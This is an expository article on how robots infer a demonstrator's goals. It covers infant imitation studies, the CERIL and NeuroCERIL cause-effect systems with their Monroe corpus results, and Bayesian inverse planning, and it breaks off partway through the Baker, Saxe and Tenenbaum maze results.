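# Inferring High-Level Goals from Human Demonstrations for Autonomous Planning

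## From copying actions to inferring goals

Goal inference from demonstration is an area of robotics and artificial intelligence in which a machine (the learner) learns what a person (the demonstrator) wants done by watching the person do it. The demonstrator performs a task once or a few times, and the learner receives a recording of the performance (the demonstration), which may be a video, a log of object positions or a list of actions. The learner infers what the demonstrator was trying to bring about and passes this goal to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal from the current scene. This scene may have different furniture in different places, and a robot arm may carry out the actions. The planner can choose entirely different actions from the demonstrator's, provided the result is the same. If the learner infers the wrong goal, the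 planner will reach it just as reliably as it would the right one.

Behaviour cloning, the main alternative, leaves goals out. Engineers collect pairs of situations and actions from demonstrations, then train a policy, a function from what the robot senses to what it does next, to produce the demonstrator's action in each situation. This requires no vocabulary for describing goals, and it may be enough for a robot that repeats one job at one bench. Problems arise in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The developers of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, noticed that a human driver never strays far from the road, so their recordings contained no examples of how to get back onto it.

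A new kitchen layout can put a robot in situations that its recordings do not cover. If a person lifts a bowl and sets it on a stove to the left, the same movement in a kitchen with the stove on the right puts the bowl on bare counter. A different body causes similar problems, because the recording shows a human shoulder, elbow and five fingers, and a gripper on a differently jointed arm may have no corresponding movement. Tracking the bowl instead of the arm avoids the problem of different bodies but not of different layouts. Demonstrations from many kitchens would help, since a policy could learn from them that the bowl ends up on the stove wherever the stove is, but a single demonstration contains no such variation. Goals are useful because they leave out irrelevant details. Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* that if the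 aim is to get a bowl, it does not matter which hand takes it or whether it comes from the cabinet or the dishwasher.

### One demonstration, two goals

Huang and colleagues give an example of why inferring goals is hard. A bowl and a cracker box stand on a kitchen counter, with the box between the bowl and the stove. A person moves the box into a storage area and then puts the bowl on the stove. The person may have wanted the box in storage, or may have moved it only because it was in the way. Huang and colleagues' system judges such cases by the paths that the objects take.

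To put that question to a machine, someone has to write the kitchen down in terms that a planner can use. A predicate is a statement about the scene that is true or false, such as on_stove(bowl). At the start on_counter(cracker_box), on_counter(bowl) and hand_empty are true, while path_clear(bowl), which says that the bowl has a free route to the stove, is false. A planning domain lists the predicates together with the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the predicates it changes. A simplified domain for this kitchen needs two actions:

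| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| store(cracker_box) | on_counter(cracker_box), hand_empty | in_storage(cracker_box) and path_clear(bowl) become true; on_counter(cracker_box) becomes false |
| put_on_stove(bowl) | on_counter(bowl), hand_empty, path_clear(bowl) | on_stove(bowl) becomes true; on_counter(bowl) becomes false |

The simplification leaves out the fact that Huang and colleagues do not list a clear path among the symbolic preconditions of moving the bowl. Whether the path is clear is a geometric fact that a system has to compute from the shapes and positions of the objects.

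A goal, in this notation, is a list of predicates that must be true at the end. The demonstration leaves two candidates:

- Store and cook: in_storage(cracker_box), on_stove(bowl)
- Cook only: on_stove(bowl)

The final scene satisfies both goals, so it is not enough to tell which one the person had. The sequence of actions is not enough either, because someone who wanted only the bowl on the stove would still have had to move the box first. A planner with either goal, starting from the original counter, returns the same two actions in the same order.

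If the box starts at the far end of the counter, where it blocks nothing, the two goals lead to different plans. A planner with the store-and-cook goal still carries the box to storage, while one with the cook-only goal leaves it alone. If the storage area is full, the store-and-cook goal has no solution, but the cook-only goal has one if the domain includes an action for pushing the box aside. If the box is already in storage, both goals lead to the same single action, so an observer can't tell from the plan whether the learner inferred the wrong goal.

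Huang and colleagues assume that the human and the robot share a planning domain, with the same predicates and actions in both kitchens, even if the objects are in different places and the robot's arm moves differently. Someone must write that domain, and the candidate goals cannot include anything it has no predicate for, such as keeping the counter tidy or handling a bowl gently. A list of end conditions also leaves out how the demonstrator worked, which is mostly an advantage for cooking spam but would be a serious problem for a dance step.

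### What children copy

People settle cases like the cracker box easily, and psychologists have spent decades studying how. One proposal is that observers rely on the principle of rational action, which is that people tend to pursue their goals by efficient means, within the limits of their situation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely describe the principle as relating a goal, an action and the constraints of the scene, so that an observer who knows any two can infer the third. Someone watching the cook sees the action and the kitchen, and infers the goal from them.

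That assumes an observer who looks past the movements. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether 18-month-olds do this by showing them failed actions. He built five toys that no child could have seen before, including a dumbbell that came apart when pulled firmly and a box with a buzzer that sounded when someone pressed a button with a stick. Forty children were split into four equal groups. One group saw an adult complete the act with each toy three times. Another saw the adult try and fail three times, with the hand slipping off the end of the dumbbell, for example, or the stick landing beside the button. The adult gave no verbal or facial sign of having failed. Of the two control groups, one saw no demonstration and the other watched the adult handle the toys for the same length of time without attempting the act. Each child then had 20 seconds with each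 toy.

Children who had seen only failures produced the intended act in 80% of trials (40 of 50), and those who had seen it succeed did so in 76% (38 of 50). Control children produced it in 24% of trials without a demonstration and 20% after watching the adult handle the toys, so the toys alone do not explain the result. Trial and error does not seem to explain it either, because the children who saw failures went to the intended act almost directly, after about five seconds on average.

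In the handling group, the adult made pointless movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inward, and nine of the ten children copied at least one. Only two of the 30 children in the other groups made similar movements. So children of this age will copy a movement when a demonstration has no apparent goal for them to pursue instead.

In a follow-up with 60 children, Meltzoff replaced the adult for half of them with a mechanical device whose pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled outward and slipped off just as the fingers had. Of the children who saw the human attempt, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the machine's. The children paid almost full attention to both displays. Meltzoff concludes that children interpret people, but not things, in terms of goals and intentions. However, no group saw the machine succeed, so the low figure could also mean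 that toddlers are less inclined to imitate machines in general. The failed-attempt task is still in use. *I wanna be like you* (2025) reports that, among 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months, those who did well on the task also tended to do well at reproducing sequences of actions.

In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested whether infants consider an action's efficiency when they imitate it. They showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by leaning forward and pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants in the hands-free group tried the head movement, compared with 21% in the hands-occupied group. All the infants also used their hands. The researchers argued that a person whose hands are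 full has an obvious reason to use her head, but that reason doesn't apply to an infant with free hands. If the person could have used her hands and didn't, she must have had some other reason, which makes the odd movement worth trying.

The result became famous and has been disputed ever since. Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a rival, mechanical explanation in 2011. Infants prop both hands on the table when they lean forward to touch a lamp with their head, so the hands-free adult's action looks like one their own bodies can do, while the action of the adult in the blanket does not. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) describe how Paulus's group had an adult rest her hands on two balls on the table. Her hands were occupied but in the right place, and the infants imitated her often. They imitated less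 when a button held the blanket and her free hands hung beneath it. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that hands under a blanket may well look occupied to an infant, who may also not know what a button does. This is a fair objection to the button result, but it doesn't address the result with the balls.

Infants may have copied the head movement less often when the adult's hands were occupied because the blanket distracted them. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, first reproduced the original difference, with ten of 14 infants copying the movement when the hands were free and four of 14 when they were not. They then had the adult wear the blanket, hands occupied, through a five-minute warm-up so that infants could get used to the sight, and 11 of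 15 copied the movement. If infants were reasoning about constraints, the longer exposure should have made the constraint plainer and copying rarer. Beisert and colleagues infer that the strange outfit had distracted infants from the head. They also tested the converse by putting red smiley faces on the table beside an adult with free hands, but the result was less clear. Eight of 15 infants copied the movement, which did not differ significantly from either of the original conditions.

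Heimann and colleagues did not find the effect. Across two studies with 63 children, 12 of 26 copied the head movement when the adult's hands were visible and 17 of 37 did when a blanket covered them, or 46% in both cases. The adult never said she was cold or acted cold, which may have mattered, although an earlier study of 12-month-olds had found the effect without such remarks. Infants can also fail to copy an odd movement by someone whose hands are free. In *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors*, children the same age as those in the 2002 experiment watched an adult hit a cup with an elbow, but used their hands instead.

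Two of the original researchers have since revised their account. Király and colleagues concede that the 2002 explanation was close to unfalsifiable, since it counted both copying and not copying as signs of rational inference. In a new experiment with 69 infants, they found the original difference between the hands-free and hands-occupied conditions only when the adult looked at the infants and spoke to them. When the adult ignored the infants, who watched from across the room, it did not matter whether the adult's hands were free. Explanations based on posture or distraction do not predict this result, but the experiment had no group that was already used to the blanket, so it does not refute Beisert's finding. On the revised account, an infant whom an adult addresses expects to learn something and treats an unexplained movement as an extra subgoal, in this case using the head to light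 the lamp. The way the infants copied is consistent with this account, since only three of the 28 who imitated began with the forehead, while the others used the mouth, nose or cheek, or merely brought the head close.

As in the cracker-box question, the infants had to work out whether using the head was part of the goal or only a means to it, and their answer seems to have depended on whether the adult was teaching them. Older children often copy even steps that plainly do nothing, such as tapping a box before opening it. Psychologists call this overimitation. *I wanna be like you* reviews research finding that it grows with age, persists in adults and occurs even in children who know a quicker way.

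The lamp experiments are weak evidence that 14-month-olds weigh efficiency when they decide what to copy. Separate evidence on what infants expect to see is somewhat better. *Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) reviews two decades of work with infants too young to reach for objects, some of which finds that they expect other people to reach efficiently, under certain conditions and without training. A machine learner that uses the principle of rational action needs it to be roughly true of the demonstrator, an adult in a kitchen, whether or not babies reason by it. Engineers should worry about the effect of an audience, because a person showing a task may exaggerate, slow down or take a longer route to make a point.

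### Three meanings of "causal"

Researchers in this area use the word "causal" for different relations, and the kitchen contains all of them.

An intention, in the technical sense, is a goal or subgoal that the learner treats as the hidden cause of the actions it observes and infers from them. When a person puts the bowl on the stove, for example, the learner infers that the goal was to have it there. This inference doesn't require a theory of mind. Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, proposes that one-year-olds interpret actions by a "teleological stance" that attributes no mental states to anybody. Similarly, a program that stores an intention as a list of predicates need not represent anyone's mental states.

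Actions cause changes in the world. Carrying the box to storage makes in_storage(cracker_box) true and clears a path for the bowl. A planning domain records this relation in its effects, and a planner depends on it. It is also the easiest relation to check, since a robot can move a box and look at what happened. In the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *What do infants know about actions they cannot yet perform?*, Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke says that infants understand, before they can handle objects themselves, that people cause their own actions and, by acting, cause changes in the world.

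Features of the scene cause a person's choices. If the person moved the box because it was in the way, they would have left it alone had it stood at the far end of the counter. Likewise, on the 2002 reading of the lamp experiment, the adult used her head because of the blanket. The two candidate goals for the kitchen involve the same changes to the scene but different reasons for touching the box. One demonstration, with the box in one place, cannot show what the person would have done had it stood somewhere else. Researchers call it causal confusion when a learner mistakes a feature that merely accompanied a choice for the one that caused it.

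## Explaining actions by the intentions that could have caused them

If an intention is the hidden cause of an action, inferring what a demonstrator wanted is a kind of diagnosis. A doctor who sees a rash and a fever looks for an illness that would produce both. This is abduction, or reasoning from effects to their possible causes. Its conclusion can be false even when every premise is true, because another illness may produce the same symptoms. A machine that reasons this way needs a list of the effects each cause can produce and a rule for ranking explanations.

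In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen applied this pattern to plan recognition, the problem of inferring someone's plan from their actions. They assumed that the observer has a complete library of possible plans and their steps, and that people pursue as few separate plans as their actions allow. In one of their examples, a person fetches a gun and goes to the bank. A hunting trip would explain the gun and cashing a cheque would explain the bank, but a robbery explains both, so the observer concludes that the person is planning a robbery, even though they could be a hunter who needs cash.

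Researchers on medical diagnosis developed a similar scheme, parsimonious covering theory, in the 1980s. It links each symptom to the disorders that can cause it, and any set of disorders that accounts for all the symptoms is a valid explanation, or cover. In *A Cognitive Robotic Imitation Learning System Based on Cause-Effect Reasoning*, Katz (2017) extended the theory to demonstrations, where steps, unlike symptoms, usually have to occur in a certain order, and where intentions cause smaller intentions before they cause visible actions. Katz developed the resulting system, CERIL (Cause-Effect Reasoning for Imitation Learning), during doctoral work with James Reggia.

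### Covers

CERIL represents its knowledge as a causal relation, a set of pairs that each link one intention to an ordered list of actions or smaller intentions it can cause. An intention may appear in several pairs, one for each way of carrying it out, and several intentions may share the same list. When an intention causes a list, it causes all of its items in order. Every item includes its parameters, such as the object and hand involved, and the state of the scene just before it happened.

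An intention can cause smaller intentions, which in turn cause actions. These form a tree, and the intention at the root explains the actions at the leaves. A cover is a sequence of roots whose leaves, read from left to right, are exactly the observed actions. An action also counts as a cover of itself, so every demonstration has at least one cover, the list of observed actions.

Since that cover explains nothing, Katz keeps only top-level covers. A cover is top-level if the causal relation contains no intention that causes a consecutive run of the cover's items. If there is such a run, the learner can replace it with its cause to get a more general explanation, which leaves the planner more choice about how to act in the new scene.

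A top-level cover may not be the simplest one. Suppose intention X can cause actions A and B, intention Y can cause C, and intention Z can cause A, B and C. If nothing in the library causes X followed by Y, then both "X, Y" and "Z" are top-level covers of the same three actions, and the learner needs another rule to choose between them.

### Nine actions, one intention

Davis, Katz and colleagues (2022) illustrate the causal relation in *NeuroCERIL* with two recipes that also work for a small kitchen example. To relocate an object, a person grasps it, moves the hand to a new place and lets go. To swap two objects, a person relocates the first to a temporary place, the second to the first's old spot, and then the first to the second's old spot.

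Say the bowl stands on the left of the counter and the cracker box on the right, and the demonstrator swaps them by way of a tray. The recording contains nine actions:

| Observed actions | Intention that can cause them |
|---|---|
| 1. grasp(bowl, hand) 2. move(hand, tray) 3. release(hand) | relocate(bowl, tray) |
| 4. grasp(box, hand) 5. move(hand, left_spot) 6. release(hand) | relocate(box, left_spot) |
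| 7. grasp(bowl, hand) 8. move(hand, right_spot) 9. release(hand) | relocate(bowl, right_spot) |

CERIL's inference algorithm, EXPLAIN, has two phases. In the first, it fills a table with every intention that can by itself account for an unbroken stretch of the demonstration. The table starts with nine entries, one for each action as its own cover. EXPLAIN then looks up runs of neighbouring entries in the causal relation and finds that relocate can cause actions 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. A run such as move, release, grasp matches nothing. On the next pass, EXPLAIN can treat the three relocations as effects. They match swap(bowl, box), so it adds an entry for actions 1 to 9. Another pass finds nothing new, and the phase ends with 13 entries.

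Both the names and the parameters have to match. If the demonstrator had finished by putting the bowl in the sink, the swap recipe would not fit, and the best explanation EXPLAIN could return would be three relocations.

In the second phase, EXPLAIN joins entries from the table into covers, working from left to right. It checks each partial cover as it grows and drops it as soon as it ends in a run that some intention can cause. This demonstration has nine covers. Each of the three groups of three actions can appear as it stands or as a relocation, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 covers, and swap on its own is the ninth. EXPLAIN drops seven of the nine because they contain grasp, move, release, which a relocation can cause. It drops the cover made of three relocations when the third is added, because swap can cause that run, so only swap remains.

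The remaining explanation does not include a tray. A robot with two arms could do what the demonstrator wanted by holding the bowl in the air with one hand while moving the box with the other. The library that Davis and colleagues describe includes this method as a separate recipe for swap.

### Guarantees and running time

Katz proves that EXPLAIN is sound, meaning that everything it returns is a top-level cover, and complete, meaning that it misses none. Both proofs take the causal relation as given, so if the library wrongly lists something as a possible effect of swapping, EXPLAIN will return the wrong answer.

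The results on running time are more mixed. Let N be the number of observed actions and M the length of the longest list that any intention can cause. For a fixed library, the first phase takes time polynomial in N, with an exponent of up to M² + 1. M reached 6 in the libraries that Katz tested, which gives a worst-case bound proportional to N³⁷. This bound is loose, and EXPLAIN always finished within a second on the robot's tasks.

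The second phase takes time polynomial in N and in the number of top-level covers, which can itself grow exponentially with N. It did so when the demonstrator stacked blocks into letters. Demonstrations with 8, 10 and 13 block moves had 256 (2⁸), 1,024 (2¹⁰) and 8,192 (2¹³) top-level covers. The number doubled with each move because the library allowed two readings of the move and EXPLAIN lists every combination. The demonstrator might have intended to bring the block to its destination, or to bring it to the hand and then from the hand to the destination. Both readings lead to the same tower.

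### Trials on a robot

Katz tested CERIL on Baxter, a two-armed humanoid robot. The demonstrator worked in SMILE, a virtual tabletop where a person drags objects with a mouse and the software records each grasp, movement and release. This avoided the need to recognise actions in video. The main task was to maintain a docking station for hard drives, in which each slot has a fault light and a switch that must be off before anyone removes the drive.

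In one of the simplest demonstrations, the person opened the drawer, turned off a switch, dropped the drive beside the red light into a bin and closed the drawer. SMILE logged this as ten events. EXPLAIN reduced them to four intentions. It found two equally short explanations, which differed only in whether the third intention was to discard the drive or to move it to a free spot in the bin.

There were eight demonstrations of dock maintenance and three of block stacking. The robot attempted each of them four times from new starting positions, always with a single demonstration to go on, which makes 44 trials. CERIL matched the objects in the demonstration to those on the table, and its planner worked out new movements. The plan was correct in all 44. The robot's hands did less well:

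- In the dock trials, 3 of 32 failed. One drive jammed in its slot, the robot dropped another while passing it between grippers, and an arm knocked over a third.
- In the block trials, 97% of individual block movements succeeded, but a tower needs many of them in a row, and the robot completed 9 of the 12 trials.

For comparison, the University of Maryland's *Supplemental Information* reports that five people who watched similar demonstrations succeeded after one viewing in 17 of 20 cases. The sample is tiny, and the test was meant only to check that it is fair to expect learning from one demonstration.

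The plans' perfect score is weaker evidence about inference than it seems. The people who built CERIL also wrote the intentions in its library and chose the tasks, which Katz describes as intentionally simple. When several explanations tied for shortest, they all led to the same behaviour, so the trials included no case in which the robot could have understood the actions but mistaken their purpose.

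### The Monroe corpus

A harder test used a hierarchical task network (HTN) that other researchers had written. An HTN is a library of recipes for dividing tasks into subtasks. A program used this one to generate the Monroe Plan Corpus, which contains 5,000 artificial plans for emergency services in Monroe County, New York. For each plan, the program picked a goal, such as clearing a wrecked car from a road, and broke it down into smaller tasks until only actions remained. In one plan, the goal is to get medical attention for a patient. A driver takes a truck to the patient, the patient climbs in, the driver goes to a hospital, the patient climbs out and the hospital treats them. EXPLAIN received only these five actions, not the goal.

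Katz stopped it on 162 of the 5,000 plans because it ran for more than ten minutes. On the other 4,838, it took 20 seconds on average, and its output included the true goal 4,796 times, or 99.1%. Counting the stopped runs as failures lowers the figure to 95.9%.

Katz suspects that most of the 42 misses are errors in the corpus, and some evidence supports this. In one plan reproduced on the University of Maryland page, a work crew is supposed to travel to Henrietta, but it gets into a truck at a shopping plaza in Pittsford and immediately gets out. At least two other plans have the same fault.

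The more serious weakness is that EXPLAIN often returned more than a thousand covers for a single plan, so the true goal was often one of many candidates. One reason is that actions can omit information needed to identify the goal. In the Monroe library, the intention to clean up a hazard on a road can cause a single action, a call to the federal emergency agency, and the call does not name the road. Every pair of places in the county is then a possible explanation. The state of the world would show which explanation is right, but the corpus does not store it. Katz reconstructed part of the state from the preconditions and effects of the actions, but where that was not enough, the number of possible explanations grew.

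CERIL's score is similar to the 97.4% to 99.8% that other systems had scored on the same corpus, but the scores measure different things. Some of those systems got credit for naming the right type of goal even if the details were wrong. CERIL got credit for including the right goal in a list of any length, while the others made at most four guesses per plan.

### Choosing among covers

To shorten these lists, Katz compared seven rules for choosing the most parsimonious covers. A good rule keeps the true explanation and discards nearly everything else.

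The comparison used the 11 robot demonstrations, the Monroe corpus, and a modified Monroe corpus. Every plan in the original corpus serves exactly one goal, which unrealistically favors short explanations. Katz therefore deleted the highest level of intentions from the library, so that explaining most plans required a sequence of intentions, as a kitchen demonstration often would. Only 2,861 of the modified plans had one clear correct answer and could be scored.

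| Rule | Prefers covers with | Truth kept: robot tasks | Truth kept: Monroe | Truth kept: modified Monroe | Covers left from 8,192 for 13 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cardinality | the fewest intentions | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Irredundancy | no intention that could be left out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8,192 |
| Maximum depth | the deepest causal chain | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 8,192 |
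| Minimax depth | the deepest shallowest chain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8,192 |
| Minimum parameters | the fewest distinct objects and places | 100% | 93.1% | 95.2% | 1 |
| Minimum forest size | the fewest items in all the trees together | 45% | 23.0% | 22.2% | not reported |
| Maximum forest size | the most items in all the trees together | 0% | 43.5% | 82.6% | not reported |

The Monroe percentages count only plans for which EXPLAIN had found the true explanation, so they measure how often each rule then discarded it. The percentages for irredundancy also exclude plans for which the filter had not finished after five minutes, when Katz stopped it.

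Irredundancy, the traditional standard in work on diagnosis, is almost useless here. It rejects a cover if an intention can be removed without leaving any action unexplained, but each intention in a top-level cover usually explains actions that the others don't. The rule never rejects the true explanation, but only because it rejects so few covers. The two rules based on depth have much the same problem.

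Forest size is a poor basis for choosing an explanation, whether the rule favors the most items or the fewest. In the robot tasks, favoring the most items always split the demonstrator's single intended move into two intentions, first to the hand and then to the destination.

Minimum cardinality was the best rule on the original Monroe corpus. It left only the true cover for 3,898 of the 4,838 completed plans, and at most 12 covers for 90% of them. It never discarded the true cover, because every true cover in that corpus consists of one intention and no cover can be smaller. On the modified corpus it still kept the true cover almost every time, but left more than 100 covers for 42.3% of plans.

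Minimum parameters, a rule that Katz introduced, worked better. It favours explanations whose parts involve the same things. If a work crew drives to Mendon and somebody clears a wreck, the rule selects a wreck on the road from Mendon over one on a road from Hamlin. On the modified corpus it left one cover for 56.9% of plans and at most 16 for 90.4%, but it discarded the correct cover about one time in twenty. The rule might well suit a robot that has to act on one explanation, although it would misread a person who really did want two unrelated things.

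One argument for preferring explanations with fewer causes is based on probability. If the possible causes are rare and about equally likely, and reliably produce their effects, the most probable explanation tends to be among those with the fewest causes. Earlier researchers had proved this for diagnosis with one layer of causes and no ordering. Katz points out that nobody has shown it holds for chains of ordered intentions.

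### Prediction instead of enumeration

EXPLAIN can start only after the demonstration is complete, and it goes through the demonstration several times. By contrast, a person who sees someone pick up a bowl already has some idea of what may come next, and revises it if something else happens. NeuroCERIL, the 2022 successor, works similarly. It runs on a simulated neural network that stores and executes a reasoning procedure Davis and colleagues wrote in a form of LISP.

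When an action occurs, NeuroCERIL looks up the recipes that begin with that type of action. Each recipe becomes a hypothesis about the demonstrator's intention and predicts the next step. In the swap example, grasping the bowl matches both relocate and the mid-air version of swap, in which one hand holds an object in the air. Both predict that the same hand will move next, and it moves to the tray. Relocate then predicts a release, while the mid-air swap predicts that the box will move. The demonstrator lets go of the bowl, which completes relocate but doesn't match the mid-air swap's prediction.

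NeuroCERIL processes a completed intention like an observed action. Relocate(bowl, tray) now spans the first three actions and triggers the other version of swap as a hypothesis, which predicts that the box will go to the bowl's old place. That hypothesis is also complete after two more relocations.

At each moment in the demonstration, the program also keeps a pointer to the intention that gives the shortest chain back to the start. After the ninth action, for example, the chain through individual actions has nine links, the chain through relocations has three, and the chain through swap has one. At the end, the program follows the pointers backwards to find the shortest explanation without listing the others.

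NeuroCERIL's answers were equivalent to CERIL's minimum-cardinality explanations for all 11 of the robot demonstrations. The cost grew roughly in line with length:

| Demonstration | Actions | Intentions in the explanation | Simulation steps | Stored memory states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a faulty drive | 7 | 3 | 353,825 | 197 |
| Replace a faulty drive with a spare | 14 | 6 | 653,758 | 341 |
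| Stack 13 blocks | 39 | 13 | 1,975,927 | 945 |

This is between 42,000 and 51,000 steps per action across all 11 demonstrations. Most of the memories were short-lived. In the demonstration that replaced a faulty drive with a spare, at most 20% of the memory states formed so far would be used later at any given moment, and Davis and colleagues found similar patterns in the other demonstrations. Many of the states that were no longer needed came from abandoned hypotheses, such as the mid-air swap.

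Some of NeuroCERIL's improvement over CERIL comes from solving a smaller problem. EXPLAIN returns every top-level cover, while NeuroCERIL returns one shortest explanation. It replaces its current explanation only when it finds a strictly shorter one, so if two tie, it keeps the first and doesn't report the other. Davis and colleagues support their procedure with tests instead of a proof, and the tests cover at most 39 actions. They did not connect NeuroCERIL to a planner or try it on a physical robot.

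### What the library leaves out

Both systems need a person to write down every intention and every way of carrying it out. For CERIL, Katz had to do this twice. He wrote functions for planning that take an intention and return the steps to carry it out, and another function for inference that takes a list of steps and returns the intentions that could have caused them. Ordinary program code can do things that a list of predicates can't easily express, such as searching a cluttered table for somewhere to put a drive down, but no general method can run such code backwards. If the two versions disagree, the robot may infer an intention that its planner carries out differently, and the proofs about EXPLAIN don't rule this out.

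More recent work has tried to reduce this burden in several ways:

- Learning the library. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) reviews methods that build task hierarchies from demonstrations. Several of them need an expert to label and divide up the recordings first. A less demanding one, OMPN, still needs labelled actions, a known order of skills and a hierarchy whose depth someone has fixed in advance.
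- Using the planner for inference. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) works from an ordinary HTN library and calls a planner separately for each candidate goal. This makes a second, backwards version of the library unnecessary, at the cost of many more calls to the planner. Someone still has to supply the candidates.
- Starting from sensor data. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) takes camera images and joint positions from a few demonstrations and infers a program that expresses the intent they share, where CERIL needed a tidy log of events.
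- Doing without a written model. Wen and Amado (2025) combine causal discovery, which looks for causal structure in data, with counterfactual inference about what would have happened otherwise. They report better results than the best existing methods in every domain they tested, and almost no loss when observations were noisy.

CERIL could extend its library modestly with a user's help. After it explained a demonstration in which someone switched off a slot and threw away the drive, a user could label the result "discard bad drive". The label became a new intention, which CERIL used twice to explain a later 14-event demonstration in which the person discarded two drives. But the new intention was a combination of old ones, and CERIL still cannot infer an intention that no combination of library entries can express.

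The output does not indicate when the demonstrator's intention is missing from the library. If the demonstrator wipes the counter and the library has no recipe for wiping, the cover keeps the individual movements, and the robot can only copy them. The result is worse when a known intention happens to fit. If someone grasps a bowl, moves it and releases it on a card to stop the card blowing away, a learner with only the two recipes from the swap example will report that the person wanted to relocate the bowl.

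Each recipe also requires an intention's steps to occur in the listed order with nothing in between, so if a cook scratches an itch halfway through a swap, the actions no longer match the recipe. If a task allows its steps in either order, the library needs a recipe for each order. The Monroe library, for example, has two recipes for blocking a road, one in which the cones go out before the police arrive and one in which they go out afterwards.

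Even a complete library leaves some actions ambiguous. Katz gives the example of a demonstrator who puts a drive down on top of the dock. The demonstrator may have wanted the drive there or needed an empty hand to press a switch, and CERIL's library has an intention for each. If the demonstrator presses a switch and then picks the drive up again, the intention to set the switch can explain the whole sequence, so CERIL will choose it by minimum cardinality. If the drive stays where it is, CERIL cannot tell from that action alone which intention caused it.

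The cracker box that stood between the bowl and the stove raises the same problem. Suppose the library includes storing a box both as an intention of its own and as a possible first step in getting the bowl onto the stove when the box is in the way. If the box stands at the far end of the counter, the recipe for clearing the way does not apply, and the only top-level cover is the sensible one, that the person wanted both things. If the box is in the way, there are two top-level covers, "cook" and "store, then cook". Minimum cardinality always picks "cook" because it is shorter, even if the person carried the box across the room to a cupboard when a small push would have cleared the path.

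The length of that walk is evidence about what the person wanted, but counting intentions leaves it out. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) contrasts two kinds of methods. Some match actions against a library, as CERIL does. Others use a planner to generate plans for the observed person and weight those plans by how well they match the observations. With a planner, the learner can also calculate how much effort each goal would have required.

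## Judging goals by how efficiently the demonstration serves them

Inverse planning treats a demonstrator's effort, such as how far a cook carries the cracker box to storage, as evidence about the goal. For each goal the demonstrator might have had, the learner uses a planner to work out how to pursue it efficiently. It then favours the goals for which the observed actions make a sensible plan. Nobody has to write plans for each goal by hand, because the planner can build them from the planning domain.

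### Bayes' rule and the cost of a detour

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal once the learner has seen some actions:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

P(goal), the prior, is the probability of the goal before the demonstration. P(actions | goal), the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way in this scene. P(actions) is the same for every candidate goal and doesn't affect their ranking, so the learner can leave it out:

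P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The learner multiplies each candidate goal's likelihood by its prior, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose nine in ten cooks who want the box in storage would carry it there in one trip, and three in ten who only want it out of the way would do the same. If the two goals have equal priors, the probability that a cook who makes that trip wants the box in storage is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If only one cook in ten wants the box in storage, the probability falls to 25%.

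The likelihoods have to come from somewhere, and nobody has counted what cooks with each goal do in each possible kitchen. Inverse planning derives them from the assumption that people prefer cheaper plans. If the learner assumed that people always take the cheapest plan, one wasted step would rule out the true goal for good. Most researchers therefore use a softer rule, the Boltzmann model, in which an option becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises:

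P(option) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the person prefers cheap options. If they can choose between a route that costs 5 and one that costs 6, they take the cheaper one this often:

| β | Probability of the cheaper route |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so the learner can infer nothing from their actions. At high values, even a small detour on the way to a goal is strong evidence against that goal. The value of β depends on the unit of cost, so switching from metres to centimetres requires dividing β by 100 to describe the same behaviour. The model also treats every departure from an optimal plan as noise, although people who plan badly often do so in consistent ways.

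### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people judge goals by how efficiently the observed actions serve them. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move across a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall stood in its way, sometimes with a gap it could pass through. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the dot's goal.

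Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right. If the wall was solid, an alien heading for either goal had to go round the top, and participants rated the two about equally likely until the alien was past the wall. If the wall had a gap, an alien heading for B could have taken a shorter route through it. Participants who saw the alien go round took this unused route into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the alien's last few steps were consistent with both goals.

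Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. All four used the Boltzmann model, with a penalty of 1 for a straight step or for standing still and √2 for a diagonal step, but they differed in which goals the alien could have. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw between one and four complete paths by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives each model's average correlation with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

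| Model | What the alien wants | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2 | A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3 | A final goal, perhaps with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H | Whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

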